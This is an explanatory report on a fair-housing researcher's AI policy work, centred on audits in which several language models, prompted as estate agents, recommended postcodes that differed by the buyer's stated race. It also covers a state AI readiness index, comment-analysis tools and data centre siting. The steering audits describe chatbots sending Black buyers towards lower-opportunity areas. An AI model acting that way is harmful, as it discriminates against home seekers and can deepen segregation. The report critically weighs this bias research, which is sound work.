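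According to his author's note in Nautilus, he turned to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help legislators evaluate these bills. The Eagleton Institute of Politics' *Actionable AI Insights for State Leaders* describes a tool that identifies the policy issues in a bill, matches them with entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, and generates recommendations. Scientists and policy specialists can then comment before anyone drafts a law. For example, given a bill on rent-setting software, the tool might identify tenants' privacy as an issue, find the corresponding risks and suggest limits on data sharing. A housing economist might add that the bill's definition of such software would also cover ordinary spreadsheets.

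The published descriptions don't name the language model or report how often it misreads a bill. They also don't make clear whether the fellowship produced a separate guidance document. NFHA credits Akinwumi with an "AI policy framework" in one event biography and an "AI policy tool" in another, but these may be the same thing.

The fellowship's other product is an index of how ready each state is to use AI in public services. Akinwumi developed it with Ojobo Agbo Eje, Itzhak Yanovitzky and Kristoffer Shields, and the New Jersey State Policy Lab funded it. They have called it both the State AI Preparedness Index and the State AI Readiness Index. It has four parts, or pillars:

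| Pillar | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Government | Regulation, strategy and safeguards |
| AI workforce | Skilled workers and the strength of the local AI industry |
| Data | Quality, availability and how well the data represent the population |
| Infrastructure | Energy, networks, hardware and cloud computing |

The team reported its first results in the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *The State AI Readiness Index* (2025). The index put about ten states in a high-readiness group, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, and about 30 in a medium group, including Texas and Illinois. The low group included West Virginia, New Mexico and South Carolina.

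The team has not published a formula for the scores. In May 2025 it was still reviewing the weights and had narrowed its work to a few states because many didn't publish the data it needed. The August 2026 slides describe the same four pillars but contain no scores.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one state scores 9 out of 10 for government, 3 for workforce, 5 for data and 3 for infrastructure, while another scores 4, 7, 5 and 6. With equal weights, the second state leads 5.5 to 5. If government counts for half the total and the other pillars share the rest equally, the first leads about 6.3 to 5.

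Even the broad groups are therefore provisional, and the 2025 article applies them inconsistently. It places Illinois in the medium group, whose members supposedly lack fully developed statewide strategies, but also lists it with California and Massachusetts as a state with a detailed policy framework. New Jersey's place near the top also deserves some caution because the project's funder and most of its researchers are based there.

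Yanovitzky and Akinwumi argue that policymakers use research more often for ideas than as a direct basis for decisions, so a tool should deliver it when they need it and in the format they prefer. They also describe the index as a tool for policy advocacy, which makes it more important to publish the scoring method. A legislator would want to know whether a low score reflects missing data, a weak technology industry or a policy the researchers dislike.

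### The dispute over innovation

Federal policy had changed by the time of those first results. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another, in which he described some existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation, told officials to find and undo measures that hindered it, and called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The administration argued that lighter rules would let American companies move faster and keep the country ahead of its rivals.

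On 1 April, Akinwumi responded to Trump's letter to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about technological leadership, scientific renewal and economic growth. In a statement from the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), he called the president's appeal for a golden age of innovation "an important opportunity" but said that genuine innovation required "addressing longstanding inequities and embedding civil rights principles". The alliance asked Kratsios to protect people from discriminatory technology, widen access to the internet, consult civil rights groups and, contrary to the administration's position, make diversity a guiding principle of technology policy.

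The statement gives no evidence that civil rights rules improve innovation. In his 2024 testimony, Akinwumi had made an economic argument, citing a Citigroup estimate that racial inequality cost the US economy $16 trillion over 20 years. But that figure covers inequality of every kind and doesn't show how a fairness test affects the value of an AI product. His study with FairPlay is more relevant because it suggests that a lender can sometimes reduce disparities without losing accuracy. However, it doesn't measure what the tests cost or how long they take, which is what advocates of deregulation object to.

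## Testing AI models for steering, and other work since late 2025

Early in 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios heads, asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should include. More than 10,000 organisations and individuals responded, far too many replies for an advocacy group to read in search of allies. Akinwumi's lab built the AI Action Consensus Tool (AACT) for that search and demonstrated it on 19 November 2025.

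The tool turns the comments into an interactive display of shared positions and recurring themes. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *From Comment to Consensus* (2025), the intended users are policymakers, advocates, and housing and lending companies. Akinwumi called it "an NLP tool to spot AI issues + build coalitions", referring to natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse human language. For instance, a tenants' group that wants landlords to explain automated rejections might find that a credit union has asked for the same thing in lending.

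The White House had already published its plan in July, so the tool came too late to influence it. In May and June 2026 the lab applied the idea to live disputes, using four language models to sort public comments on proposals by HUD and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to cut back protection against disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance reported that a significant majority of comments opposed HUD's proposal and that the bureau's also met significant opposition. The title of its report on the bureau, *The People of America Said No*, is too strong, because people who write to regulators choose to do so and campaign groups often organise their letters. The alliance was also in litigation against the bureau.

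### The steering audit

The lab's research on chatbots began with property adverts. In a poster, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) described a test on 800 listings, 200 in each of four cities. The models wrote highly positive descriptions whose tone barely changed with the prompt or the data. The lab then studied where models direct people to live.

It published the results in June 2026 as a preprint, *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), with Akinwumi as last and corresponding author. The team tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2 in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. Each prompt told the model to act as an experienced local estate agent and suggest five postcodes for a homebuyer from out of state. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or didn't state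 a race.

The shortest prompt gave no other details. A longer one added one of four sets of preferences, such as a budget and a short commute, or nightlife and walkable streets. The longest also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities, list them and use them. There were nine versions of the prompt in all, one without preferences and eight with them. The researchers ran each version 20 times for every combination of city and identity, for a total of 2,880 runs per model and 20,160 across all models.

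Two prompts described a homebuyer who was moving to Chicago with two small children, valued safety and community, and wanted a four-bedroom house in a quiet area with good schools and parks. The prompts differed by one word, "Black" or "white". GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black postcodes on the South Side to the Black buyer, and many of these scored poorly on the researchers' index of opportunity. They recommended mainly North Side postcodes to the white buyer, where scores were generally positive. The word "Black" changed the answer, since Hispanic buyers and buyers of no stated race also got mostly North Side postcodes.

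Akinwumi explained results like these in a webinar for the Wisconsin Realtors Association, which Larsen (2026) covered in *The Fair Housing Question* for the trade outlet RISMedia. Akinwumi said AI models are "not discriminatory by rule" but "discriminatory by interpretation". Nobody has programmed GPT-4o to keep Black families off the North Side, but the model has to turn a phrase like "good schools" into a list of postcodes using associations it learned from text about the city. If those associations vary with the buyer's race, the list will too.

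He also warned that such phrases can act as proxies. This is a separate problem from treating buyers differently, because a model could interpret "good schools" as mostly white areas for every buyer. Houston may be an example. When the prompt asked for inferred priorities there, no model significantly steered Black buyers towards Black areas, but some significantly favoured white areas for both Black and Hispanic buyers.

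The best support for his explanation comes from the profile of a buyer who cared about budget and commute, which tended not to produce steering except in Houston. Anyone can check a 30-minute drive on a map, but "a strong sense of safety and community" is much more open to interpretation by the model.

### How strong is the evidence?

The webinar report names no models and gives no effect sizes, but the preprint has both. For each model, city and buyer, the researchers calculated how often each postcode appeared among the recommendations. They then compared this with the share of residents of a given race, using Spearman's rank correlation:

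ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of postcodes, and d is the difference between a postcode's rank by racial make-up and its rank by how often the model recommended it. Suppose five postcodes are 5, 15, 30, 60 and 90 per cent Black, and they receive 10, 5, 20, 40 and 25 per cent of a model's recommendations to Black buyers. The ranks differ by one for four postcodes and match for the other, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite.

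In Chicago, once the prompt included preferences, the correlation for Black buyers was 0.55 for Claude and 0.46 for GPT-4o. But most models in most cities showed no significant correlation. With seven models, four cities and three stated races, there were up to 84 results for each type of prompt. The paper's tables contain these significant ones:

| Information in the prompt | Towards the buyer's own group | Away from it | Total |
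|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| Race and preferences | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Race, preferences and inferred priorities | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The table doesn't support Akinwumi's statement to the estate agents that racial steering gets worse "the more you tell the system". Adding preferences increased the number of significant results, but all of the increase came from models recommending areas away from the buyer's own group. Significant results towards the buyer's own group rose from six to ten for white buyers, stayed at six for Black buyers and fell from five to one for Hispanic buyers.

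Sending Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas is also steering if their ethnicity is the reason. Ethnicity may not be the reason, because a buyer who asks for good schools without stating a race might get the same postcodes. The tables report each group's correlation separately and do not test whether it differs from other buyers'. Traditional fair housing tests use that difference as their evidence.

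Chance probably explains some of the results too. At the usual threshold for significance, about 13 of the 252 results would pass even if no model steered anyone. The tables show 63 that pass, so chance can't account for the overall pattern, but the paper reports no correction that would help identify the false positives. The largest correlation, 0.90 for Mistral and Black buyers in Los Angeles, has a p-value that implies a sample of only about eight postcodes. The calculation apparently left out postcodes that the model never recommended, although a large part of steering is what buyers aren't shown.

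The opportunity index combines seven census measures, including income, poverty and unemployment. Oddly, it counts high rent as a sign of opportunity, so an area scores lower if its rents are affordable.

Samad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested older versions of the models, without internet access, and that people rarely state their race so plainly. A chatbot is more likely to infer it from a name or an earlier conversation. They also found that results from one city didn't hold in another, which is a good reason not to generalize them to the rest of the country.

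### Advice to estate agents

Akinwumi's main message to the agents was that they remain responsible under the Fair Housing Act when they use AI. "Your license does not transfer to the AI vendor," he told them. He advised them to word prompts carefully, to be wary of adding details that identify a client, and to use their own training to judge the reply. Instead of asking for "a safe area with good schools," an agent could give a price limit, a number of bedrooms and a maximum commute, and leave out the client's ethnicity.

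He also suggested asking the model to explain its reasoning, but called this only a partial remedy. Every prompt in the audit already asked for key terms to justify the recommendations, and the steering happened anyway. "Good schools" and "strong community" sound equally innocent as reasons for the South Side and the North Side, so the steering is visible only when someone compares the two lists. Telling the model to infer the buyer's priorities first had mixed effects. Claude's correlation for Black buyers fell from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago but rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York.

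The federal housing department takes a different view of words like these. In *AS Trainor's DCL on Neighborhood Crime Data and School Quality*, Trainor criticised NFHA for telling agents to avoid crime and school reports, arguing that such caution might reduce the risk of a lawsuit but misreads the law on steering. The objection is reasonable when applied to treating "good schools" as a suspect phrase, since most parents who use it are only asking about schools. It doesn't explain the Chicago result, where both buyers used the same words and were given different places.

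NFHA has turned its research into an exercise for real estate agents. According to RISMedia, the user selects a location, a race, and whether the client is buying or renting, and the program generates a prompt to submit to an AI model. The user then decides whether the reply is discriminatory and explains why. NFHA wants to eventually have a tool that warns people about possible violations.

A single reply is hard to judge, however, because five North Side postcodes can look like good advice even when a Black client with the same needs would get five on the South Side. Agents would learn more by submitting each prompt with only the race changed, and repeating it several times because a model's answers vary. Akinwumi expected NFHA to publish a white paper with solutions within a year of the webinar, but the lab's research page did not list one in September 2026.

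### Independent audits

Researchers outside NFHA had found steering earlier. In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, So and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes in the ten largest US cities where minorities form the majority. They varied characteristics such as race, gender, family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered people by race and sent minority home seekers towards areas with less opportunity. When no race was stated, its recommendations were much like those for white people. The researchers warned that this could deepen segregation where it was already severe.

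The lab's study supports NFHA's but isn't fully independent of it, because the lab adapted NFHA's method and used the same opportunity measures. The lab also raised the question of how language models themselves could be liable under fair housing law, whereas Akinwumi told agents that the law holds them, not the AI, accountable.

More recently, *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) found almost no effect from cues to a renter's identity, such as a name or a housing voucher. Lo invented 150 renters in New York and had GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 recommend homes for each from 120 real listings, changing only the identity cues while keeping the request and listings the same. Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In the other, Claude's recommendations were $27.60 a month closer to the cheapest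 suitable homes when the renter mentioned a voucher. Another 105 comparisons, of the neighbourhoods around the recommended homes, found no effect.

As Lo points out, this result doesn't refute the earlier audits, because ranking a fixed list is a different task from naming suitable areas from memory. The models were also newer, and the cues to identity were subtler. Any of these differences could explain the result, and nobody has yet repeated NFHA's open-ended test on the newer models.

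If the fixed list made the difference, agents can take the simple precaution of giving the model actual listings that meet the client's requirements instead of asking it where the client should live. They would still have to check the prices. Lo found that for 39 per cent of recommendations, the same list included a cheaper home that was closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. The better home typically cost $900 a month less.

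Akinwumi has also cited a less formal test, from a workshop at NFHA's 2026 national conference. In notes published as datawumi in *Code, Community, and Environment*, he wrote that an AI search model responded to a white home seeker's question about New Orleans by suggesting only affluent, mostly white neighbourhoods, leaving out historically Black ones of similar character. Words such as "diversity" appeared only in results for Black profiles. He considered this consistent with his lab's audit, but his notes don't include the number of searches the workshop ran.

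### Tenant screening and AI agents

The same notes are the best guide to Akinwumi's recent priorities, although they mostly summarise what other speakers said. Tenant screening is a major topic, and speakers warned of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many landlords buy risk scores from a few companies. A tenant rejected by one careless landlord can try another, but if landlords use the same score, an old eviction record may shut her out everywhere. Housing advocates want rent reporting that counts only payments made, and credit checks based on the money going in and out of an applicant's bank account. They also want to keep using disparate impact law, the protection HUD has proposed to cut back, against discriminatory models.

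Akinwumi has said less in public about more advanced AI. In September 2025 he spoke to state regulators in Springfield about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and about AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. He wrote afterwards that these were "reshaping housing & community development", but gave no example. A few weeks later he complained that Meta's assistant kept repeating the same line when he tried to use it for a short message to his mother in Yoruba. He took this as further evidence that language models still don't understand local languages and cultures.

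### Data centres

In September 2026 Akinwumi extended his work from what AI systems recommend to where companies build data centers. His essay *From the Interstate Highway Era to AI Data Centers* appeared in *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection from the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues. The essay's subtitle is about protecting housing and health when choosing sites for infrastructure.

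American planners often routed the interstates through Black neighbourhoods, where land was cheap and residents had little political power. Thousands of families lost their homes, and those who stayed lived with the traffic and fumes. According to Axios' *AI boom fuels "environmental justice" fears in communities of color* (2025), civil rights groups say data centres follow the same pattern, concentrating pollution where property values and political resistance are lowest. The comparison fits pollution better than displacement, because highway builders demolished occupied homes, while data centres mostly affect their neighbours through air pollution, noise and utility bills.

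The main example in Akinwumi's conference notes is Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI allegedly ran dozens of methane turbines without the reviews that the Clean Air Act requires. The notes link the turbines to a rise in children's emergency visits for breathing problems in a historically Black neighbourhood, and to families moving away, but give no figures for either. The general health concern is well founded, since data centres rely heavily on fossil fuels that pollute the air (Center for Health Journalism, *The Health Divide*, 2026), but it is much harder to prove that one site caused a particular rise in hospital visits.

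In November 2026, George Washington University published the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026), which provides national evidence on where data centres are located. Gault (2026) reports in *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* that Black neighbourhoods were twice as likely to house a data centre, majority-Hispanic ones 2.6 times as likely and majority-Asian ones 4.2 times as likely. The figure for Asian neighbourhoods doesn't fit the highway comparison well, because many Asian neighbourhoods near technology hubs are expensive. Access to power and fibre cables may explain part of the pattern.

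Akinwumi's lab has made its own map, but it can't settle the question. The map plots only Meta's data centres and compares them with the locations of the National Fair Housing Alliance's member organisations. Fair housing groups tend to have offices in cities, so the map may show little more than that some data centres are near cities.

Developers argue that data centres bring jobs, property tax and further business, according to Harvard's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* (2026). Tax is probably their best argument, because a data centre can pay a county a great deal without adding pupils to its schools. But state tax breaks, which have helped to fuel the boom, reduce that benefit. In *Data center land use issues are fake*, Masley makes a different case for building, arguing that data centres mostly replace farmland, which the US has plenty of, rather than housing.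 He also accepts that developers have built many of them too close to people's homes, and Akinwumi seems to agree with him on that.

In his notes, Akinwumi favours local remedies. Towns can enforce their zoning rules on noise and air pollution, and residents can negotiate community benefit agreements, which are binding contracts with a developer. These might limit the hours when generators run, pay for air monitors and set a penalty for breaking the limits. He also recommends the data centre principles of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. One of them, listed in Nonprofit Quarterly's *How the NAACP Is Stopping Dirty Data*, is that "jobs cannot justify harm".

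The NAACP's notice that it intended to sue led xAI to add safety controls to its turbines in Memphis and remove unregulated ones. In November 2026, voters elsewhere overwhelmingly passed measures to curb data centres, as Marwick (2026) reports in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*.
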